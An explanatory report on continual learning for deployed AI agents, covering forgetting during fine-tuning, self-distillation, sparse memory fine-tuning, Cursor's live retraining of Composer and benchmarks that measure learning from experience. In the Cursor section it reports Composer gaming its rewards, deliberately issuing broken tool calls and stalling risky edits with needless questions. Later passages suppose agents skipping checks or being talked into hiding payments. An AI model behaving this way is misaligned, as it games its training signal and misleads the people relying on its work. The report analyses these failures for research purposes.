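Training the accounting agent on skills it needs every month could make it faster and more reliable, but could also damage skills it already has. The classical remedies for forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation and replay, come mostly from experiments with small networks. A large language model has billions of weights and has already trained on very varied text, so it may forget less than a small one.

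### How much large models still forget

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen thinks that language models can learn new material without losing much of what they learned before. Developers already train them in several stages with very different data, and this approach would not work if each stage wiped out much of the earlier learning. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are closer to orthogonal, so a step toward one task has less effect on the others. Pretrained networks also forget less than networks trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size.

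In their survey, Hou and colleagues describe an experiment that supports him. Ibrahim and colleagues continued pre-training models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text. The models lost almost no performance on the original text as long as the researchers replayed a little of it and carefully managed the size of the training steps.

Fine-tuning has produced worse results. Hou and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues found that models with 1 to 7 billion weights got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge as fine-tuning went on. The larger models in this range lost more, perhaps because they were better to begin with. On TRACE, a benchmark for models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, training on a series of new tasks made models worse at both and reduced their general ability.

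More recent work suggests that size alone does not solve the problem. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned three open Qwen 2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but none of the three reached high accuracy in chemistry without losing a substantial part of them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A developer's training stages use enormous and varied data, and the developer can change the mixture if the model gets worse. The data from one job are scarce and repetitive. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) warns that training on a few narrow examples, such as a single user message, is especially likely to damage a model's general abilities. Lampinen's argument therefore shows that large models can survive further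 training planned by experts, but not that they can safely train on whatever a day's work produces.

### Abilities that are only hidden

A model can score lower on a test and still have the ability being tested. For example, a model trained on ledger entries might start answering every question with a ledger entry. It would then fail a history test even if it still knew the history.

Zheng and colleagues, whose work Hou and colleagues summarise, call this spurious forgetting. The model keeps its knowledge but no longer applies it in the way the old task requires, and a little training can restore the ability. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during fine-tuning largely prevented the problem. Lampinen cites similar results from other networks, in which forgetting affected the final layers most and retraining them restored much of the old performance.

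*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that partly fit this explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.3 to 35.3 per cent on an instruction-following test, but only from 71.7 to 64.6 on a broad knowledge test. An extra round of training on general prompts, with the original model as a guide, raised the instruction score to 52.9 with almost no loss in chemistry. However, the original model may have retaught the skill instead of uncovering it.

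There is also evidence that fine-tuning changes how models represent text internally. In the 2025 experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.56 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.94 after reinforcement learning that had made the model equally good at the new task.

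### Why training on its own answers helps

In ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. Researchers call training on a model's own current output "on-policy".

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the answer or action succeeded. Because a model that learns less also forgets less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had reached the same skill on the new task. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six general benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing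 drawers.

With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task and their old scores hardly changed, but with supervised fine-tuning they did not improve without losing some of their old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The explanation that Shenfeld and colleagues propose is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

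KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)],

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. They average this over questions from the new task, so the calculation needs no data from old ones.

Suppose a supplier asks when the firm will pay an invoice. The original model gives the right date in a sentence 60 per cent of the time, the right date in a table 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong date otherwise.

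- Reinforcement learning rewards both correct forms, so they keep roughly their old proportions. If errors fall to 1 per cent, the probabilities become about 74, 25 and 1 per cent, and the divergence is 0.43.
- Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use tables might produce probabilities of 1, 98 and 1 per cent. The model is just as accurate, but the divergence is 2.74 because it has also learned to stop writing sentences.

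To test the idea, the researchers took a small network that had learned to sort digits into even and odd and to recognise clothes, trained it further on the digits, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network, whichever training method they used, and 71 per cent in the language models. A measure of how far important weights had moved, similar to the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, accounted for 58 per cent in the small network.

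The most convincing test used supervised fine-tuning with specially chosen labels. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to what the network already did. The network forgot even less when trained on these labels than when trained with reinforcement learning. Forgetting apparently depends on how far the new answers are from the old behaviour, and reinforcement learning tends to find nearby ones. In a separate comparison on the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as also penalising its wrong ones.

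Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change on the new task harms performance on old tasks, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, whereas the bookkeeper provides a correct entry to learn from.

### Learning from a demonstration

The 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues offers a way to train on-policy from such examples. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, relies on in-context learning and uses one model as both student and teacher. Applied to the accounting agent, it would work like this:

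1. As the student, the model tries to code an invoice without help.
2. As the teacher, it receives the same invoice together with the bookkeeper's correct entry. At each point in the student's attempt, it calculates how likely it would now be to write each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

After many examples, the student should behave as if it could see the demonstrations. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, because a fixed teacher fell behind and an exact copy of the student made training unstable.

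The method works only if the teacher can use the demonstration. In the tool-use task, the original model chose the right call for 42 per cent of requests without a demonstration and for all of them with one. The demonstration also changed the model's behaviour less than ordinary fine-tuning did, with a divergence from the original model of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on three tasks separately. The table shows, in per cent, its accuracy on each new task and its average score on six older benchmarks.

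| | Chemistry: new / old | Tool use: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

When one model learned the three tasks in a row, self-distillation preserved each skill while the model learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill began to decline as soon as training on the next task began.

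The method also taught the model new facts. The researchers generated training questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025. After training, the model answered 89 per cent of test questions with every detail right, compared with 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The original model scored 91 per cent with the right article in its context window, so training the weights worked nearly as well as letting the model read the article.

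A firm's records often contain results without the reasoning behind them. Training on such records can harm a model that reasons at length. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one on medical answers without explanations. Its accuracy was 31.2 per cent before training. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its reasoning and reduced its accuracy to 23.5 per cent, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

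Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry task, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. That trend is promising for larger models. But this dependence also means that the method mainly transfers into the weights what a model can already do when shown an example. If Byrnes is right that a model cannot grasp a wholly new field from text in its context window, self-distillation would teach it little about such a field.

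The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. The student sometimes picks up the teacher's phrases, such as "Based on the text...", when it has not been given a text. The demonstrations were also correct, and the researchers leave learning from unreliable ones, or from ordinary conversations with users, to future work. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up from September, describes the original method as the choice of maximum plasticity because it treats the teacher's behaviour as the complete answer, not just as a hint about how the student should change. If the bookkeeper's entry is wrong, or the teacher misreads it, the student will learn the mistake.

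### Changing only a few memory slots

Another way to limit the damage is to change as little of the model as possible. In most layers of a language model, every token passes through the same weights, so changing any of them could affect every answer. LoRA, a common method, trains only a small set of additional weights, but these also act on every token.

Lin and colleagues use a model with a memory layer, which contains a large table of slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, which holds the information. In their model of 1.3 billion weights, a table of one million slots replaced part of one of the 22 layers. Each token goes through four lookups, and each lookup uses only 32 slots. Sparse memory fine-tuning then works in three steps:

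1. The model processes a batch of new text while the software counts how often it uses each slot.
2. The software gives each slot a score that is high if the new text uses it often and ordinary text rarely does.
3. Training changes the values in the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model alone.

The score for slot i is

(cᵢ / C) × log [(B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)].

Here cᵢ is how often the new batch uses the slot, C is the batch's total use of all slots, B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 in the main experiments), and bᵢ is how many of those use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1 per cent of the use in a batch about the cleaning company. If 900 of the ordinary batches also use the first slot, it scores 0.001 and probably holds something general, such as grammar. If nine use the second slot, it scores 0.046, and training changes the second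 slot.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in many paraphrases, and then tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when training could change all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA, and by only 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning, which changed at most 500 slots at each step. The model learned the new facts just as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other methods. It also forgot much less with this method in a second test, where it learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages.

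Some of the sparse method's advantage came from its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It used a simpler optimiser than the other two methods did. When all three used the same one, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin.

Both tests involved facts, which an agent could also look up in a file. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope the method will eventually help agents improve at skills such as coding, where looking up the right passage is less useful. They had not yet tried it on such skills or on larger models.

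Most existing models have no memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an already trained Qwen model with half a billion weights. This damaged the model at first, so they had to train the new layers on general conversations before teaching the model new facts. It then learned those facts with little forgetting. But the best way to choose memory slots differed between the two question sets they tried, so a developer would not know in advance which to use for a new kind of work.

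### Parts that learn at different speeds

A memory layer limits where a model learns, while Nested Learning, an approach from researchers at Google, varies how often different parts of the model learn. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's language models to a patient who remembers life before an illness but cannot form new long-term memories. The part of the model that processes the context window adapts to every token, the weights that store its knowledge do not change after training, and no part learns at a rate in between.

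Their design fills this gap with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. In an accounting agent, one block might change after every invoice, another once a month and another once a year. The fast block would learn the cleaning company's rule immediately but might soon overwrite it. If the rule kept applying, the slower blocks would gradually learn it too, while a temporary exception would barely change them. If the fast block lost something, it could partly recover it from the slower ones. Lampinen sees a similar range of timescales in animal brains.

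Behrouz and colleagues combined these memory blocks with a component that learns how to update itself, and called the result HOPE. They tested it on learning new languages, adding new categories to a classifier, answering questions about unfamiliar documents, handling long texts and ordinary language modelling. They describe the results as promising and their designs as proofs of concept. None of the tests involves an agent that improves at a job. The choice of update rates is also a practical problem, because a firm may suddenly change a rule that has been stable for years, and a block that updates slowly would keep the old rule long afterwards.

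### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Besides the model behind its Tab feature, Cursor retrains a coding agent, Composer, on its users' work. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor started from an open model, trained it further on code and with reinforcement learning, and then specialised it using real work in Cursor. Using real work avoids a problem with practice environments. Federico Cassano, who took part in the Sequoia conversation, said these must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible because the model can sometimes detect that one is fake.

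Cursor describes each round of what it calls real-time reinforcement learning as follows:

1. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards and penalties.
3. It calculates new values for all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the model has not become significantly worse.
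5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The short rounds also keep the training close to on-policy, because the data come from almost the same version of the model that Cursor is training. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that this should limit forgetting.

Cursor reported small gains for Composer 1.5. According to daily.dev's summary, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. A later version, Composer 2.5, was much cheaper than its leading rivals. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives an average cost of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Claude Code. Such comparisons do not show how much of Composer's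 performance comes from live retraining rather than its earlier training.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. It sometimes issued broken tool calls on purpose to avoid a penalty. It also put off risky edits by asking users unnecessary questions, because it wasn't penalized for edits it didn't make. The accounting agent could similarly learn to put off risky postings if its training penalized only wrong ones.

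### One model for all users or one for each firm

Composer, like Tab, is one model for all users. If thousands of programmers dislike something it does, training can remove that behavior within a day, but the model is unlikely to learn one company's unusual way of naming files.

Cursor's procedure would also need far more data than a single firm could supply. At 150,000 tokens per monthly session, the accounting agent would take more than 500 years to produce even one billion tokens. Self-distillation can teach a model from much less data, as the disaster articles show, but the researchers had a stronger model turn those articles into many questions and answers. A firm would need a person or reliable software to do the same with its corrections.

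The alternative is to give each firm its own version of the model, or its own additional weights. A firm that chooses this, as Trajectory's customers do, does not benefit from lessons learned at other firms unless the developer also trains a shared model.

### Obstacles other than forgetting

The hardest problem may be knowing what to reward. Cursor gets a reaction within minutes, when a programmer keeps an edit or complains about it. Even that reaction is only a rough guide, because people sometimes keep code with faults they haven't noticed. In accounting, a wrong entry may go unnoticed until an audit, and the bookkeeper's silence until then could mean approval or inattention. If the harness treated every uncorrected entry as a success, training would reinforce the agent's undetected mistakes. Explicit corrections are more reliable, but an agent that is already fairly good will receive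 few of them.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, especially for replay, as Goyal and colleagues point out. On-policy methods and sparse memory fine-tuning reduce the need to keep old data. The sparse method needs only a record of how often ordinary text uses each slot, not the text itself. But every method must still train on the new data. If a client asks the firm to delete their records, the bookkeeper can delete a note about them, but finding and removing what the model's weights have absorbed about them is much harder.

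Separate versions cost money to store and run. A complete copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for 10,000 customers would need 140,000 gigabytes, and the leading models are far larger. Additional weights take much less space. A set of changed memory slots would too, since 500 slots in the model that Lin and colleagues used come to about one megabyte. Separate versions also cost more to run, because it is harder to process many customers' requests together when each customer's weights differ. Lampinen thinks that expense and technical difficulty, more than any flaw in the methods, often prevent developers from combining notes with frequent weight updates. He expects this to become easier as smaller models reach the performance that now requires large ones.

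Finally, someone has to test the model again after each update. Cursor can do this several times a day because software can run most tests of code, but automatic tests detect only the kinds of damage they were designed to measure. In the chemistry experiment, ordinary fine-tuning halved the model's score for following instructions, but its score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, rose from 71.1 to 73.7 per cent, so a developer who checked only Winogrande would have missed the damage. The TRACE results suggest that developers also need to test safety after every update, even when the new training had nothing to do with safety.

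If each customer has a separate version, the number of tests grows with the number of customers. Ten thousand firms that each retrained their model once a month would need 120,000 rounds of testing a year. The developer could write the general tests once and reuse them, but only the firm could say whether its agent still handled its own suppliers correctly. The bookkeeper might keep fifty old invoices with their correct entries as a test.

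## How learning from experience is measured

The bookkeeper can retest the agent on fifty old invoices to find out whether it has got worse. This won't show her whether six months of work have made it better, because an ordinary score combines what the agent learned on the job with what it could already do on its first day.

An agent's gain from experience is its score on a set of tasks when it can use everything it has retained, minus its score in a stateless control, where the harness wipes all of this before each task. Suppose agent X scores 80 per cent with its experience and 79 per cent without it, while agent Y scores 55 per cent with and 35 per cent without. Y learned more, because its gain is 20 points and X's is 1. X may have learned nothing, since chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three points if each score comes from 400 tasks. X is still more able, and a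 firm that needed an agent today should choose it.

### Order, difficulty and extra attempts

An agent's score can rise over time without any learning, or fail to rise even though the agent is learning, as these invented scores (in per cent) show.

| | Work gets harder: with experience | Control | Work gets easier: with experience | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Month 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
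| Month 3 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

An agent's score can stay flat as the work gets harder, even if by the third month the agent does 20 points better than it would without its experience. The score can also rise by 20 points because the work gets easier, even if the agent has learned nothing. Comparing the agent with a control that lacks its experience, on the same tasks in the same month, separates learning from changes in difficulty.

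The order of the tasks also affects the gain. Suppose one task out of ten reveals how a firm splits its invoices, and the other nine require this knowledge. An agent that gets the revealing task first can use the knowledge in all nine others, while an agent that gets it last can't use it in any. The gains would be very different even if both agents were equally able to learn, so a tester should average over several orders.

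Extra attempts can also look like learning. An agent that solves 30 per cent of tasks on one try will solve 51 per cent in two independent tries and 66 per cent in three, even if it learns nothing from its failures. The control agent therefore needs as many attempts as the agent with experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) deals with a related problem in machine-learning research, where an agent writes and runs code, produces several solutions and selects one within a fixed budget. The benchmark separately measures how retained state changes the agent's starting point, exploration and final result. An agent that starts a project with the best program from its last one may get a better result without having become a better researcher.

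The control should differ from the agent only in lacking what the agent has retained. If the tester also deleted the firm's ledger, the measured gain would include the value of having a ledger, which any new employee could also use.

Most agent benchmarks can't measure learning because their tasks are largely unrelated. *Continual Learning Exam* compares 23 other benchmarks, and in 13 of them later tasks make no use of earlier work. In some of the rest, such as Gaia2 (Froger and colleagues, 2026), earlier work matters for only some of the tasks, or is helpful but not necessary.

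### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures gain directly. It has six sequences of problems, in software engineering, database queries, disease forecasting, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker. The problems in each sequence share some regularity that the agent can discover from experience but could not have known from its training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that remembering earlier problems would help with later ones.

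In the database sequence, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

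Each system went through every sequence five times, in orders that could differ between runs. The researchers also ran it without any history on the same problems. Since the six kinds of work have different scoring scales, they divided the gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (R − R₀) / (M − R₀).

R is the average reward with experience, R₀ is the average reward in the stateless control, and M is the maximum. Agent X from the earlier example would score 1/21, or about 5 per cent, and agent Y would score 20/65, or about 31 per cent. The division has the drawback of inflating small gains near the top of the scale, where a rise from 98 to 99 counts as 50 per cent.

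Normalised reward is calculated in the same way as gain, but R₀ is replaced by the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without experience, which serves as the fixed reference for all systems. Reward therefore measures how well a system performs in the end, while gain measures how much experience contributed to that performance.

The systems store their experience in different ways. "Full history" keeps the entire conversation in the context window. "Notepad" lets the model keep its own notes, Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a playbook. Claude Code and Codex use compaction when the conversation gets long. The last column, the cost of a run divided by the gain, is not in the paper.

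| System and model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost per run | Cost per point of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 | $1.20 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 | $1.62 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 | $0.91 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 | $0.92 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | $49.6 | $2.54 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 | $1.73 |
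| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | $7.6 | $0.46 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 | $1.86 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13.3 | $1.41 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 | $7.30 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 | $1.83 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.2 | $2.45 |

All twelve systems improved with experience, but the best achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. The notepad system with Sonnet 4.6 is a real example of agent Y. It improved almost as much as GPT-5.4 did with its full history, but it still ended up barely better than GPT-5.4 with no experience.

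Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation works better than dedicated memory systems, but their figures only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history at the same cost, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did slightly better than the full history. The margins of error are also wide, at ±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with the full history. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists the same costs but slightly different scores, with Claude Code tied with the leader on gain.

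The sequences also favor keeping a full history because they are short. Each contains only tens of problems (301 across all six), so an agent can keep most or all of the record in context. Six months of office work would not fit, and an agent that had to choose what to keep might do better with a good memory system. The researchers did not test any method that trains the weights. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how much the newest ones would gain.

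The gains behind this average vary widely between kinds of work. The leading system gained most in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In radio monitoring, an agent has to map the channels in use over 90 scans of the radio spectrum. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, and an agent without experience misses every one that is silent at the moment, so an agent can gain a lot by keeping a list of them. In the disease studies, an agent has to infer how an outbreak behaves from data full of misleading correlations, and no system managed to do this. A high average gain could therefore come from good record-keeping alone.

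### Beliefs that outlast the facts

Agents often formed a wrong belief early in a sequence and kept it even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues also observed agents doing the opposite, relying too much on the latest problems and neglecting older ones that were still relevant.

To separate retention from adaptation, they divided the gain at the points where the environment changes. The gain on the first problem after a change counts as stability, because the agent can rely only on what it learned before. The gain on later problems, after the agent has received feedback from the new conditions, counts as plasticity. Chen and colleagues used the same two words for different calculations, so their figures are not comparable with these. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost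 no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions and was lost when those conditions changed.

Agents can also recover after such a change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compares scores with and without experience for 20 models in 18 environments, each with 16, 24 or 32 tasks in a row. Scores with experience rise from task to task, while those without stay low. In the sequences of 24 tasks, performance drops at tasks 9 and 17, when the environment changes, and then recovers. A benchmark that stopped at task 8 would have missed the drops, and stopping at task 9 would have made the agents seem much worse at learning than they were.

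The same benchmark checks how much the agents' retained experience covers of each environment's structure and rules. GPT-5.4 steadily covered more of the structure, but its performance stayed far below that of the other models shown. A tester who looked only at its notes would have concluded that it was learning well.

A success score also may not show how many actions an agent needs to adapt. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts them. When the tools' names showed what they do, all models finished the tasks in about 25 to 27 actions. When the names gave no clue and the agent had to find out what each tool does, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 81 actions, and when the tools also changed places partway through, it needed 152. Persistent memory reduced the number for another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 216 to 175 under the hardest conditions. Even a perfect learner would need some extra actions to discover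 the new arrangement after the tools change places.

### Tasks with something to pass on

If an agent does not improve over a series of tasks, it may be a poor learner, or the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful for the later ones. To distinguish these cases, *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, online research and language reasoning. Controlled sequences were arranged so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks could be reused in later ones, while naive sequences did not guarantee this.

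For an accounting agent, a controlled sequence might start with reconciling a supplier's account, go on to allocating shared costs, and end with a monthly report that requires both. A naive sequence might be three unrelated jobs for three clients. If the agent does no better on the report than its stateless control, the problem is in the agent or its memory, because the earlier tasks gave it practice at work the report requires.

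Agents with different memory designs scored about the same on the naive sequences. The controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well the agents picked up new knowledge. Memory often helped only a little on the naive sequences and on tasks held back from the sequence, and it sometimes made the agents worse.

A controlled sequence shows whether an agent can reuse experience when reuse is possible. It tends to overstate the benefit at work, where nobody arranges tasks so that each prepares for the next. A naive sequence may understate the benefit, since most jobs have more continuity than a random collection of tasks. To predict its own gain, a firm would need to test an agent on its own tasks in the order they arrived.

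*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), which tests agents that act in physical surroundings, measures whether experience transfers to different tasks instead of whether it helps when the same task is repeated. Before each of 100 advanced tasks, the agent practises on two related basic tasks and either keeps the experience in context or turns it into skills. A control attempts the advanced task without practice. Both methods use the same basic tasks, so a difference between their results comes from how the agent stored its experience.

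### What the Continual Learning Exam measures

The Exam, from October 2026, is much larger and closer to office work than these benchmarks. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations and use nearly 24,000 real files. Each task has five levels. In one task, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. At level 1, the agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chip. At level 3, it adapts the fixes to the old design, and at level 5 it writes warnings for customers who have already bought chips.

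An agent must pass each level of a task to unlock the next, and it passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist. If the agent fails a level, all the remaining levels of that task count as failed. An AI evaluator grades the work and has access to reference answers that the agent can't see.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with fixed weights. Each went through the 120 tasks in the same order and could keep notes and skills throughout. In one run, the agent could submit only once per level. In a second complete run, an agent whose submission failed was told which checklist category the work fell short in, and could revise and resubmit once.

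The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels in the first run and 47.7 per cent in the second. In the second run it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3 per cent). Across the 17 systems, the median improvement from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points.

None of these numbers measures gain, because the two runs differ in whether the agent may correct its work, and retained experience was available in both. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and explains that a matched comparison, in which the harness is reset to its initial state before each task, "would assess" what retained knowledge contributes, but it reports no such run.

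A second submission would raise the score even for an agent that learned nothing from the feedback. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing any level it attempts. With one try per level, it passes 19 per cent of all levels on average, because failing a level ends the task. With two independent tries, its chance of passing a level rises to 75 per cent, and it passes 46 per cent of all levels on average. Real agents improved far less, probably because they tend to fail a level twice for the same reason. Isolating the effect of feedback would require a third run with two submissions and no feedback.

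Even where feedback does help, the agent uses it within the same assignment. If a bookkeeper returns a report with the note "check the budget codes" and gets a corrected version an hour later, she has seen the agent respond to criticism, but she won't know whether it remembered the correction until she sees its next report.

The results by level are also hard to interpret. In the second run, the median share of tasks remaining falls from 62.5 per cent at level 1 to 8.3 per cent at level 5. This drop doesn't necessarily show a failure to build on experience. Each level removes some tasks, so the share can only fall, and the average checklist grows from 19 items to 37.

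Another statistic seems to show the opposite. Among tasks that had passed level 1, the median share that also passed level 2 was 55 per cent. Among those that had passed level 4, 80 per cent passed level 5. Experience might explain this, but so might selection. Suppose half the tasks are easy, so that an agent passes each level 90 per cent of the time, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 50 per cent. By level 5, nearly all the surviving tasks are easy. Even with no learning, the pass rate among survivors rises from 76 per cent at level 2 to 87 per cent at level 5.

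The agent's files also complicate the measurement, because work from earlier levels stays available. In 88 of the 120 tasks, the instructions or checklist for some later level refer to that work. An agent with no notes could open the list of bug fixes it made at level 1 and use it at level 4, just as the accounting agent could look up last month's postings.

The Exam is still useful for comparing whole systems on long professional work. When they could revise, the same six models passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels with the harness Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent with OpenClaw. These scores don't show whether Hermes-Agent retains experience better or simply has better tools. Small differences in scores may also reflect grading errors. The AI evaluator agreed with people on 96.9 per cent of checklist items, but a level has 27 items on average, and a single wrong judgement can cause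 a good submission to fail.

The missing control would be easy to add, because the Exam already allows a test to start at any level, with the necessary files from earlier levels supplied. Researchers could give level 3 of a task, with the same standard set of earlier files, to a fresh agent and to one that had worked through levels 1 and 2. Any consistent difference between their results would come from what the second agent had retained.

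### Agents that keep running

Benchmarks usually end after a few dozen tasks, but a deployed agent may run for months without anyone clearing its state. As its memory and history change, it can become less reliable, though it may still answer fluently and confidently. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) calls this decline "agent aging". For example, an accounting agent that remembered the cleaning company's split as 60–40 in spring might remember it as 50–50 by autumn, and its reports would look as professional as before.

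Wiping accumulated state is one possible remedy, but it can also make results worse. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents carry out long data analyses, building up programs and intermediate results. The researchers reset this working environment once, partway through a task, and compared the remaining answers with those from a run without a reset. The reset helped on tasks where the uninterrupted agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. This makes sense, since losing good work should hurt an agent more than losing bad work. But part of the pattern may be chance, because rerunning the tasks even without a reset would tend to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest.

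Agents in the same benchmark also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, 4.3 fewer on average by the late stages. They may have become familiar with the data, or they may have stopped checking. Only comparing their accuracy with a control could show which explanation is right.

Safety tests also go out of date when an agent changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a government institute's test results normally hold until the developer releases the next version. If the system learns from its users, the results begin to lose their value on the first day of deployment.

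Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a system's behaviour develops over time. Nobody could retest thousands of copies after every change, so they propose that developers run copies through many different simulated histories before release, to find out what the system can become and how likely each outcome is. After release, monitors would try to predict how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

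To test the accounting agent this way, a developer could simulate six months of its work at fifty different firms. Some bookkeepers would correct every mistake, some would correct none, and a few would try to talk the agent into hiding payments. The average gain alone would be a poor summary. If half the copies improved by 20 points and half got worse by 10, the average would be a gain of 5 points, which would mislead any firm that relied on it because no copy changed by that amount.

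The simulated histories would also have to react to the agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that what a system does affects what it experiences next. A fixed list of tasks would never reveal this effect. For example, an accounting agent that asks fewer questions will receive fewer corrections, and it may take this as a sign that it was right to ask less.

They also want evaluators to measure what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Training has already changed such tendencies in unexpected ways. When one developer rewarded a model for a "nerdy" style of conversation, the model began to mention goblins more often. A user's feedback could gradually have a similar effect. An accounting agent praised for speed might start to skip its checks, and measuring its improvement on routine invoices would not reveal this.

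Prediction is the harder part of this proposal. The researchers acknowledge that it may face the same obstacles as forecasting other changing systems, such as the weather, where small early differences can grow until no forecast is reliable. Simulating histories is more practical, because developers can already do it with agents that learn through notes.

### A test for the accounting agent

A firm or developer could combine these methods to find out how much an accounting agent learns from six months of work.

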